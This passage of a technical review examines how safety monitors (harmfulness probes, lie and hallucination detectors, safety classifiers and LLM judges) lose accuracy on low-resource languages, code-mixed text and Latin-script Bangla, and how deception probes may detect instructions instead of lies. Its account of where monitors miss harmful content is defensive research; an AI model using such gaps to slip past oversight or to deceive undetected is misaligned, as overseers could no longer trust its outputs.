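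Even rewording can have this effect. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a monitor whose AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when requests were reworded. But of the requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were framed persuasively. A translated prompt is also reworded, so some of the shift that Aziz and colleagues found may reflect unfamiliar phrasing rather than the language itself.

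Hard negatives, harmless prompts that sound harmful, cause false alarms in English too. At their default threshold, the probes in Tsatsos's study flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Schwarz's probes did worse, flagging 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in his 70 matched pairs at their original thresholds. Resetting the thresholds on matched pairs still left average error rates of 23% to 33%.

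Since XSTest was written in English, the drop that Balani and Panda report in Amharic adds to any weakness the probe already has on new English prompts. Tsatsos's work suggests that this weakness is not negligible, despite Balani and Panda's near-perfect English scores.

### How both findings can be true

The two papers tested different distinctions. Aziz and colleagues show that probes trained on high-resource languages can often tell a blunt harmful instruction from an everyday request in low-resource languages, and that a few examples in those languages can improve the threshold. Balani and Panda replicate the first result with easy negatives. Using hard negatives, they find that it doesn't extend to telling a harmful request from a harmless one with similar wording, at least for an English-trained probe in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic.

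A single probe can have both a shifted threshold and lost separation. Suppose an auditor sets a Swahili threshold using a few AdvBench and Alpaca translations. The probe may then work well on most ordinary traffic but wrongly flag harmless questions about killing a Python process or the history of a massacre. Resetting the threshold with XSTest examples would reduce these false alarms but miss more harmful requests, and neither error would disappear, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. The auditor would need a different probe, perhaps one trained on hard negatives in Swahili. Neither paper tried this, so it is unknown whether it would work.

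How much the weakness matters depends on what the probe is for. A developer screening millions of everyday conversations may care mostly about easy negatives, because they make up most of the traffic. A hospital, newsroom or security firm routinely handles harmless requests about drugs, violence or malware, so results on easy negatives would poorly predict how many false alarms it would get.

All of these probes classify prompts, not replies. Most of the models in the multilingual studies have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the two that Kompella and Mahajan studied have about 30 billion. These are all much smaller than the largest models in use. Larger models may represent Amharic better, which could improve a probe's separation without any change to how the probe is trained.

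## Probes for lies and false statements

The probes in the previous section read a user's request, so they can't show whether the model's reply is correct or honest. Other probes look for falsehood, and they have one of three targets:

- A truth probe predicts whether a claim is true, whoever wrote it.
- An error probe predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong. Researchers often call such an answer a hallucination and the probe a hallucination detector.
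- A deception probe predicts whether the model is saying something that it has reason to regard as false.

Error and deception can come apart, for example when a model names the capital of Australia:

| The model's information points to | The model answers | Wrong answer? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | no | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | yes | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes |

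An error probe should flag both "Sydney" answers, while a deception probe should flag only the two answers that contradict the model's own information, one of which is correct.

A model can also have information in one language that it lacks in another. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but got it wrong in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The correct English answer doesn't make the Hindi one a lie, so a study of lies in Hindi has to check what the model gets right in Hindi. *Did you lie?* (2026) includes this kind of check, testing lie detectors on models whose beliefs the researchers have verified.

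Even within English, a probe that works on one target may miss others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for several kinds of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A truth probe can also fail after a simple change of wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes usually scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

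### A perfect score on lies in four languages

The strongest claim of transfer between languages is about detecting lies. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies achieved an AUROC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and facts about capital cities. To get honest answers, Nyoma asked plain questions. To get lies, the prompt told the model to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong. Each activation h(x), taken about two-thirds of the way through the model, became a list of 48 numbers. These were its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 neutral English prompts, a₁ to a₄₈:

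c(x) = [cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a₄₈))]

A logistic probe learned from these lists to separate the English lies from the honest answers. The fiction prompts averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest prompts 42.8, so Nyoma repeated the test after padding the honest prompts to the same length with neutral filler. The AUROC was still 1.0 in all four languages.

The padding makes length an unlikely explanation, but the wording still differs, because all of the lies and none of the honest answers follow an instruction to play a fiction game. A probe that detected this instruction would score 1.0 without detecting lying itself. It could also transfer to Russian, because the model may represent the Russian instruction much like the English one.

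Nyoma tested a change of wording, but only across model families. In the second kind of prompt, the model played a bluffing game and had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. Changing the prompt lowered scores more than changing the language did, which suggests that the perfect scores depend partly on the shared prompt. Padding also lowered the score of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Microsoft's Phi-3, from 0.96 to nearly 0.

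Other work shows that a probe can detect instructions instead of lies. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted responses that stated no answer, so the responses did not differ in lying. The probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely detected uninstructed deception, which is the kind that mostly interests auditors.

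The lies in the cross-language test were also wrong answers, and the test had no control for this, so a probe that detects errors might have scored just as well. Nyoma did control for it in a separate English experiment with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. One copy of the model learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answers, the copy that had also learned the right ones had 2.1 to 2.3 times the "residual rank", a measure of how much of the activations' structure lies outside their eight main directions. The trigger word may account for some of this difference.

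A fairer test would include fiction games in which the true answer stays true, and use different prompts for training and testing. It would also need low-resource languages, since Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German all have plenty of training text. Balani and Panda's harmfulness probes worked well in such languages but not in Amharic.

### Wrong answers in languages with less data

Researchers have tested error probes in such languages, with less impressive results. Datta and colleagues asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for facts such as the capital of a county. They marked an answer wrong if it didn't contain the reference answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict the mark from the model's last layer as it began to answer. The table gives averages over the four models for capitals, using a probe that reads the output of the layer's attention component:

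| Language | Answers marked correct | AUROC, trained on the same language | AUROC, trained on English | AUROC, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The English-trained probes do little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but probes trained on those languages reach about 0.70. The activations must therefore contain information about wrong Urdu answers that the English probes don't use. Training one probe on all five languages recovers most of the loss, so a developer may not need a separate probe for each language.

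Datta and colleagues explain the failure with an invented example in which correct English answers score about 5 and wrong ones about −5, while correct Urdu answers score about −10 and wrong ones about 10. A threshold of 0 classifies every English answer correctly but gets every Urdu answer wrong, although a probe trained on Urdu would classify the Urdu answers perfectly.

They read the last layer because earlier work had found no benefit from using others, but this may have made transfer look worse than it could be. The middle layers may depend less on the language, as they did in Kompella and Mahajan's study. The script of the answers may matter too. The English-trained probes came within about 0.02 of the Bengali-trained ones on multiple-choice exam questions, where the answer starts with a letter from A to D in every language, but were 0.15 behind on capital cities.

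Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer much less than the models do in low-resource languages, because accuracy falls by more points than AUROC. However, the two drops aren't directly comparable, because accuracy on open questions can fall to 0, while an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For capitals in Urdu, accuracy fell by two-thirds, and the same-language probe lost a third of its advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice humanities questions in Bengali, the models and the probes both lost more than half of their advantage. Labelling errors may account for some of these losses. When people checked answers about capitals, they agreed with the automatic marks 90% of the time in English but 80% to 82% in the other languages, where disagreements often arose because a correct name had more than one spelling.

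How well an English-trained detector transfers also depends on the audited model. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, in English and Arabic. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong. The detector used the model's token probabilities and measures of how its activations and attention change from layer to layer. These are the AUROCs on Arabic answers:

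| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Transfer between languages caused no loss of performance in Phi-4-mini, but it failed in ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built specifically for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues rescaled each language's features separately to the same distribution before training and testing, so a general shift in the features can't explain the losses, and a new threshold wouldn't fix them.

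Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report higher figures in *MultiHaluDet*, including for Amharic, using a detector that combines activations from many layers. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC on the HaluEval benchmark was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.983 in English to 0.758 in Amharic. The best rival method's AUROC fell further on HaluEval, from 0.954 in English to 0.623 in Amharic.

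Alvi and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained the detector on English alone, so these figures don't establish that an English-trained detector works in Amharic. They also gave the audited model existing answers rather than using its own, which makes the detector closer to a truth probe than an error probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated these answers, and the team kept the English labels. In the TriviaQA test, the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small Gemma model, so the detector could have scored well partly by telling their styles apart.

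### Truth that a model encodes but doesn't output

The results for Urdu suggest that a model can hold information in a form that an English-trained probe can't use. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair Fact-Checking* that a model can also fail to use such information in its own verdicts. They tested eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They prompted the models in the language of the claim to answer with the English word TRUE or FALSE.

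A model's output head turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token. Ahmad and colleagues took the score for TRUE minus the score for FALSE as the model's verdict on a claim. Llama-3B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, where guessing would give about 0.5. A linear probe on the model's activations for the same Arabic claims reached 0.871. The team fitted a new probe in each language, so this result shows that the model encodes the truth of Arabic claims but doesn't show whether an English probe would detect it.

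A score near chance can simply be the result of a faulty tokeniser. DeepSeek-67B at first scored 0.501 in Chinese because its tokeniser was discarding every Chinese character, so the claims never reached the model. With a working tokeniser it scored 0.855. The team then checked that tokenisation preserved every prompt in every model, which rules out the same fault for Llama-3B in Arabic.

To find out how much of the gap between languages comes from poor read-out, Ahmad and colleagues compare the output head with the probe. If H is the head's AUROC and P the probe's, the gap between English (en) and another language (x) is:

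H_en − H_x = (P_en − P_x) + [(P_x − H_x) − (P_en − H_en)]

On average, the head scores 0.046 lower outside English than in English, and this gap has two parts. The first is missing information, which even a probe can't recover. The probe averages 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, a drop of 0.026. The second is poor read-out, the extra amount the head loses compared with the probe outside English. The head falls short of the probe by 0.066 in English and 0.086 elsewhere, a difference of 0.021. The differences were calculated before rounding, so they don't exactly match the rounded figures.

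The average hides large differences between models, which the same calculation brings out:

| Model | Missing information | Poor read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Llama-70B | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.051 | −0.037 |

The two smallest models account for about 90% of the average read-out loss. The loss averages 0.003 in the other six. DeepSeek's negative figure may be a mistake, because Ahmad and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.861 for it outside English, but its results for the seven languages average 0.830. Using 0.830 would raise the average loss for the six larger models to 0.008, which is still small.

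The probe also has an advantage over the head because it learns from 750 labelled claims of the same kind. Nearly three-quarters of the claims are about twin cities, shared borders and official languages, so the probe could have learned some patterns specific to the dataset as well as truth. Ahmad and colleagues say the dataset includes fact-checked news, but the 18 sentence templates they list all express encyclopedic facts.

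### Correcting the read-out with a shift and a rotation

The team's correction, RoSh, changes the activations and leaves the model's weights alone. At up to three layers, it replaces the activation h at the point where the model answers:

h ← (h − μ_x) R + μ_en

Here μ_x and μ_en are the average activations in the other language and in English. R is a rotation that brings the claims' activations as close as possible to those of their English versions. To find it, the team subtracts the averages and stacks the activations in two matrices, A for the other language and B for English. The singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ then gives R = UVᵀ. This step needs translated pairs of claims but no truth labels, although the team used labels to choose the layers.

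Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the method with activations of only three numbers and an output head that reads the first. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). The head scores the true claims 2 and the false ones −2. The Arabic versions have an average of (5, 5, 0), and the rotation turns (a, b, c) into (b, −a, c):

| Claim | Arabic activation | After subtracting the average | After the rotation | Score before | Score after |
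|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| True | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| False | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| False | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) | 6 | −2 |

The English average is (0, 0, 0), so adding it changes nothing. Before the correction, the true claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false claims, so no threshold can separate them. The second number separates them perfectly (7 for true, 3 for false), but the head doesn't use it. Only subtracting the average wouldn't help, because both groups would then score −1 and 1. The rotation moves the difference to the first number, which the head uses.

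In the real models, RoSh closes 75% of the gap with English on average. The share is about two-thirds when calculated from the averages in the control experiments (0.820 before RoSh, 0.853 after, and 0.870 in English). Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic rises from 0.523 to 0.841. Mistral-7B's rises from 0.646 to 0.896 in Portuguese, but only from 0.585 to 0.674 in Arabic. When the team fitted the rotation to claims paired with the wrong English versions, the average fell to 0.621, so the benefit depends on matching claims with the same meaning.

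A rotation can't add information to an activation, so the improvement shows that the head had not been using all the information already there. The average gain of 0.036 is larger than the 0.021 attributed to poor read-out because, after the correction, the head is closer to the probe in the other languages than in English, which makes up for some of the missing information.

### Consequences for judges and lie detectors

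An LLM judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" gives its verdict in the same way as a model that must answer TRUE or FALSE, so a judge whose Arabic verdicts are no better than guessing may encode the right answer but not output it. If so, a developer with access to the judge's activations could train a probe on its activations for Arabic text, or apply a correction like RoSh, instead of replacing the judge.

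Ahmad and colleagues showed this for verdicts on facts but did not test safety verdicts. A fact such as whether a border exists doesn't depend on the language of the question, but a verdict on a long reply depends on the reply's context and on what the annotators count as harmful. The benefit might also be small for large judges, since the larger models lost little to poor read-out. Even if perfectly aligned with English, the judge would still make the mistakes it makes in English, such as accepting harmful help that follows a warning.

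Poor read-out could also mislead an auditor who looks for lies by flagging contradictions between a truth probe's score and the model's statement. In Arabic, Llama-3B's verdicts would often contradict an accurate probe, although nobody had asked the model to deceive and nothing suggests that it did. The auditor would record more lies in Arabic than in English, when the real difference was how well the output head reads each language.

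## Text that mixes languages

Most of the tests so far gave the auditor text in a single language, but an auditor may also meet at least five kinds of mixing:

| Kind of mixing | Example | Tests on auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between sentences | A Korean question about an English passage | Classifiers, on prompts that also differ in other ways |
| Switching within a sentence | A Hindi sentence with English nouns | Classifiers on prompts, and a probe on answers to mixed questions |
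| One language in another's script | Bangla in Latin letters | Classifiers on prompts |
| A reply in a different language from the prompt | An English reply to a Telugu prompt | Judges, but only in passing |
| Drift into another language | A Konkani reply that slips into Marathi | Judges have graded replies for it |

Models often reply in an unexpected language because users rarely say which one they want. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English, and only 45 specified the language of the reply. In a related test, GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions containing Chinese noun phrases. Replies to Korean questions with English phrases were usually in Korean, but about 5% contained a sentence in an unrelated language such as Japanese or Russian.

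An auditor can't infer a reply's language from the prompt, and the reply's script can be misleading too. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) counts text as English if more than 70% of its tokens use only basic Latin characters. By that rule, 99.9% of one model's mixed Indian-language outputs in Latin letters counted as English. Software that used this rule to choose an auditor would send Tamil written in Latin letters to the English auditor. Script also can't be used to distinguish related languages that share it. *Konkani LLM* (2026) uses a judge to check Konkani replies for Marathi and Hindi, which works only if the judge can tell the three languages apart.

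### Safety classifiers on mixed prompts

Kumar and colleagues compared classifiers on two English test sets and on mixed versions of them. The first, CSRT, uses the jailbreak prompts from MultiJail, and its mixed version combines up to ten languages. The second, Aegis 1.0, also has a fully translated version. These are the F1 scores, including those of MD-Judge, another open classifier:

| Classifier | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
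|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 52.8 | 83.4 | 59.1 | 73.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.9 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

The DuoGuard figures for CSRT correct a probable mistake in the published table, where its score barely changes, from 89.2 in English to 89.3 on mixed prompts. Kumar and colleagues report both numbers elsewhere as DuoGuard's scores on the English MultiJail prompts, and their text names Llama Guard 3 as the only classifier that held up. The table probably swaps two of DuoGuard's scores. Yang and colleagues made their own mixed version of MultiJail and also found a large drop for DuoGuard, from 90.6 to 71.2, while Llama Guard 3 fell by only 3.6 points.

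Kumar and colleagues give two scores for each classifier on each version of CSRT because, as with XSafety, they had GPT-4o relabel the prompts twice, once with the instructions written for Llama Guard 3 and once with those for Aegis. The table above uses the Llama Guard 3 labels. Using the Aegis labels instead changes the scores by about a point at most, so the choice of instructions matters little here, but GPT-4o could have made the same mistakes both times.

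All six classifiers do better on the mixed version of Aegis than on the full translation. They also do better on mixed CSRT prompts than on MultiJail's translations. MD-Judge, for example, averages 38.5 on those translations. This may be because a mixed prompt contains enough words in a language the classifier knows well. If so, these classifiers struggle mainly with particular languages rather than with switching between them.

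Like MultiJail, CSRT has too few harmless prompts to measure false alarms well. If precision is close to 100%, the drop in Llama Guard 2's score from 77.5 to 65.9 means that its recall fell from about 63% to 49%, while Llama Guard 3's recall stayed at about 66%. However, Llama Guard 3 could have begun flagging more harmless text without much effect on its score. CSRT also contains no replies.

### The same language in Latin letters

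Changing the script can matter more than mixing languages. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 2,049 prompts, each in three forms. The first was in Bangla script. For the second, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. For the third, a translation model respelled the Bangla in Latin letters.

| Classifier | Unsafe prompts missed: Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters | Safe prompts flagged: Bangla script | Mixed | Latin letters |
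|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 4.7% |

Mixing languages raised the miss rates by only two or three percentage points. When the prompts were written in Latin letters, PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe ones. PolyGuard also flagged more safe prompts, so changing its threshold alone couldn't restore its performance. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts of both kinds, so a lower threshold might catch some of the unsafe ones it missed. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more unsafe prompts but flagged nearly 20 times as many safe ones, which wouldn't show up in a test made up mostly of harmful prompts.

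Kabir and colleagues also trained their own classifier, BanglaShield, which sorts prompts into four levels of severity. When trained only on Bangla script, it had an average F1 of 87.2 on that script, 76.3 on mixed prompts and 39.4 on Bangla in Latin letters. Training on all three forms raised the Latin-letter score to 84.4. However, the same translation model produced the Latin spellings in both the training and test prompts, whereas people spell Bangla in Latin letters in many different ways. In addition, more than four-fifths of the safe test prompts are customer complaints built from templates, and these are much easier to recognise as safe than hard negatives.

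This is one of the few tests of mixtures without English, because some of the added words are Hindi or Urdu. Six general-purpose models, prompted to classify the same texts, lost about two points of F1 on average whether the added words were English, Hindi or Urdu. The results for PolyGuard and the other safety classifiers aren't broken down by the language of the added words.

All of these mixtures are artificial. *Lost in Localization* (2025) uses text closer to everyday language, written in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an F1 of 71.2 on hateful Singlish text but 29.8 on insults. Without a comparison with standard English versions of the same texts, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the mixing.

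### A hallucination probe for Hinglish

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested error probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The dataset has 5,674 questions (2,242 in Hindi, 1,190 in English and 2,242 in Hinglish), each about a passage that contains the answer.

Singh made the Hinglish items from the Hindi ones by using a dictionary to replace nouns, verbs and other content words with English translations. Singh aimed to replace 40% of these words and left the grammatical words in Hindi. For example, *shikshak ne kitab padhi* ("the teacher read the book") could become *teacher ne book padhi*. The remaining Hindi words stay in Devanagari script, whereas many people type Hinglish entirely in Latin letters.

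Three models answered the questions, and Singh trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was faithful to the passage or hallucinated. The probes read the activations either just before the answer or at its last token. These are their AUROCs:

| Model and position | English-trained, on Hinglish | Hindi-trained, on Hinglish | Hinglish-trained, on Hinglish | English-trained, on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
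| Llama-3.1-8B, before answer | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, end of answer | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.811 |
| Mistral-7B, before answer | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.893 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B, end of answer | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before answer | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, end of answer | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0.837 |

English-trained probes scored 0.88 to 0.94 on Hinglish, and Hindi-trained probes did better in every case. On average, the English-trained probes scored 0.034 lower than probes trained on Hinglish, and the Hindi-trained probes scored 0.010 higher. The signs in Singh's table of these differences are reversed relative to its caption. Singh concludes that the signal remains strong in code-mixed text.

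The Hindi-trained probes had an unfair advantage, because the Hinglish test items are their training items with some words replaced. The Hinglish-trained probes were tested on questions outside their training set, which may be why the Hindi-trained ones sometimes beat them. About half of the Hinglish items also have an English version in the English training set.

### Whether the Hinglish labels are right

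A more serious doubt concerns the labels. Singh compared each answer with one reference answer and counted it as faithful if the F1 for shared words was at least 0.5. By this rule, the models were much less faithful outside English:

| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

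Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful. Singh takes the low rates as evidence that the models hallucinate far more in Hindi. That may be true, but the scoring rule could also have marked many correct answers wrong.

Singh gave the models English instructions with the Hindi passages, so some may well have answered in English. An answer of "Delhi" would score 0 because it shares no words with the reference "दिल्ली". In the Hinglish passages, the answer may have been one of the words replaced with English. If the reference stayed in Hindi, a model that copied the English word from the passage would be marked wrong.

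A correct answer can also fail because it is long. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among n words, the F1 is 2 / (n + 1), so any answer longer than three words fails. A one-word answer would also fail to match if a Hindi full stop were left attached to it.

The study doesn't test whether any of this happened. Singh acknowledges that the rule can reject correct answers phrased differently, but expects such errors to affect all three conditions similarly. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they would. It scored answers to questions about images by exact match, then had an LLM judge recheck the answers that failed. The recheck raised average scores by about 12% in Hindi but only 4% in English.

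If many of the labels are wrong, the probes may have learned to predict an answer's language or length instead of its accuracy. All six English-trained probes did better on Hinglish than on English, which adds to this suspicion. Datta and colleagues found the opposite with questions about capital cities, where English-trained probes scored only 0.54 in Hindi. Mistral's AUROCs are also imprecise because they depend on few faithful answers. A Hindi speaker could check the labels by reading a hundred of Mistral's rejected answers alongside the passages.

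### Judges and mixed replies

Two 2026 studies compared AI judges with people on replies to mixed-language prompts. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used prompts with an English sentence frame and parts in English, Chinese or Spanish. Two people labelled 185 replies, and the team resolved the few unsettled labels. Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the final labels in 182 cases on whether the reply was a refusal, and in 178 on whether it gave useful harmful content. Qwen3.8-Flash matched them in 183 and 177 cases, respectively.

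The published kappas of 0.78 and 0.76 for harmful content imply that only about 15 of the 185 replies were unsafe, and that each judge missed one of these and wrongly flagged six or seven safe ones. They did far better than the judge in the joint testing exercise, which missed half of the unacceptable Japanese replies. But with one miss in 15, their true miss rates could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 32%.

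Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, had GPT-4.1 sort replies to spoken prompts into refusals, off-topic replies and harmful compliance. Two annotators who speak English, German and Italian natively labelled 180 of the replies, 45 for each type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Judge and annotators agree | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 87.8% | 88.9% |
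| English with German or Italian | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| German with Italian | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Ceccatelli and colleagues attribute the low figure for German with Italian to ambiguous replies, because the annotators also disagreed most on that mixture. However, agreement between the annotators was only 2 points lower than for the English mixtures, while the judge's agreement with them was 15 points lower. Ambiguity may not explain all of the judge's drop, although 45 replies are too few to be sure. Most disputes were over whether a reply was off-topic or harmful. The judge and the annotators almost never confused refusals with harmful compliance.

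Both studies mixed languages in their prompts, but a model can answer a mixed prompt in a single language, so their results don't establish how well a judge handles a mixed reply. *IndicTalk* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade mixed conversations, and the scores were similar for native script and Latin letters. But Gemini graded quality, not safety, and a language model had written the conversations.

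Judges may also treat a reply differently if it isn't in the language of the prompt. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges choosing between two answers to an English question usually favoured the one in English. Some almost always preferred English even when the question was in another language. These results don't establish whether the bias extends to safety verdicts.

None of these studies tests a probe, a classifier or a judge on natural mixed replies that bilingual readers have labelled for safety. The tests of Latin spelling cover only prompts, and the evidence on how judges handle mixtures without English comes from 45 replies. Public chat logs such as WildChat, where Oh and colleagues found their 335 conversations, could supply real examples. Bilingual readers could label the replies, and researchers could then run each auditor on the originals and on versions rewritten in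 a single language or script.

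## When the labels change with the language

An auditor can understand a text and still lose points, because its score depends on labels that people or other models supplied. The word-overlap rule in the Hinglish study may have produced incorrect labels. In other cases, the label and the auditor's verdict are both defensible but follow different conventions.

Two people may label the same text differently because they disagree about its meaning. For example, one may read a Farsi reply that changes the subject as a polite refusal, while the other reads it as a misunderstanding. People who know the language well can often settle this. But the two may also agree about the meaning and disagree about values, such as whether a chatbot may explain how to fake a video of a politician if it adds a warning. Somebody has to choose a rule for those cases, because neither fluency nor a better auditor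 will settle them.

### Different lists of harms

Labels can change simply because the test in one language covers a type of harm that the test in another leaves out. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team counts "politically sensitive topics" as a harm, meaning deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. To test classifiers on Chinese replies, the team translated three English test sets and added a political set of its own. These are the F1 scores for Llama Guard 3:

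| Replies | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 89.8 | 87.9 |
| BeaverTails | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Average of these three | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| Political set | – | 28.0 |
| Average of all four | – | 62.2 |

On the three shared sets, Llama Guard 3 does almost as well in Chinese as in English. Adding the political set lowers its Chinese average by 11 points, more likely because Meta trained it on a different list of harms than because it handles Chinese badly. It may also lack the information about Chinese politics needed to recognise the falsehoods, which would be a weakness. Qwen3Guard-8B, which the Qwen Team trained on this category, scores at least 85 on the same set.

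### Borderline content

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application. Its user decides what to do with this label. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version in both modes on the multilingual toxicity set RTP-LX:

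| Text | Mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | loose | 97.6% | 35.4% | 52.0 |
| Prompts | strict | 89.9% | 83.2% | 86.4 |
| Replies | loose | 96.3% | 85.3% | 90.5 |
| Replies | strict | 95.4% | 97.0% | 96.2 |

The published figures imply that about 754 of every 1,000 prompts are labelled harmful. Loose mode flags 267 of these and strict mode flags 628. The other 360 or so that only strict mode flags are harmful prompts that the classifier labelled controversial. They make up about three-quarters of the harmful prompts that loose mode missed, so loose mode's F1 of 52 makes the classifier seem to overlook more harm than it did.

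The Qwen Team derived the "controversial" label from disagreement between models, so the figures don't show that people disagree about those 360 prompts. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one model was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and an example became "controversial" if the two models gave it different labels. The label therefore marks text close to a model's dividing line between safe and unsafe, which can happen because people would dispute the text or because the model interprets it poorly.

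The choice of mode also changes the gap between languages. These are the Qwen Team's F1 scores for the same classifier on RTP-LX prompts:

| Language | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Thirty others (average) | 83.9 | 43.9 |

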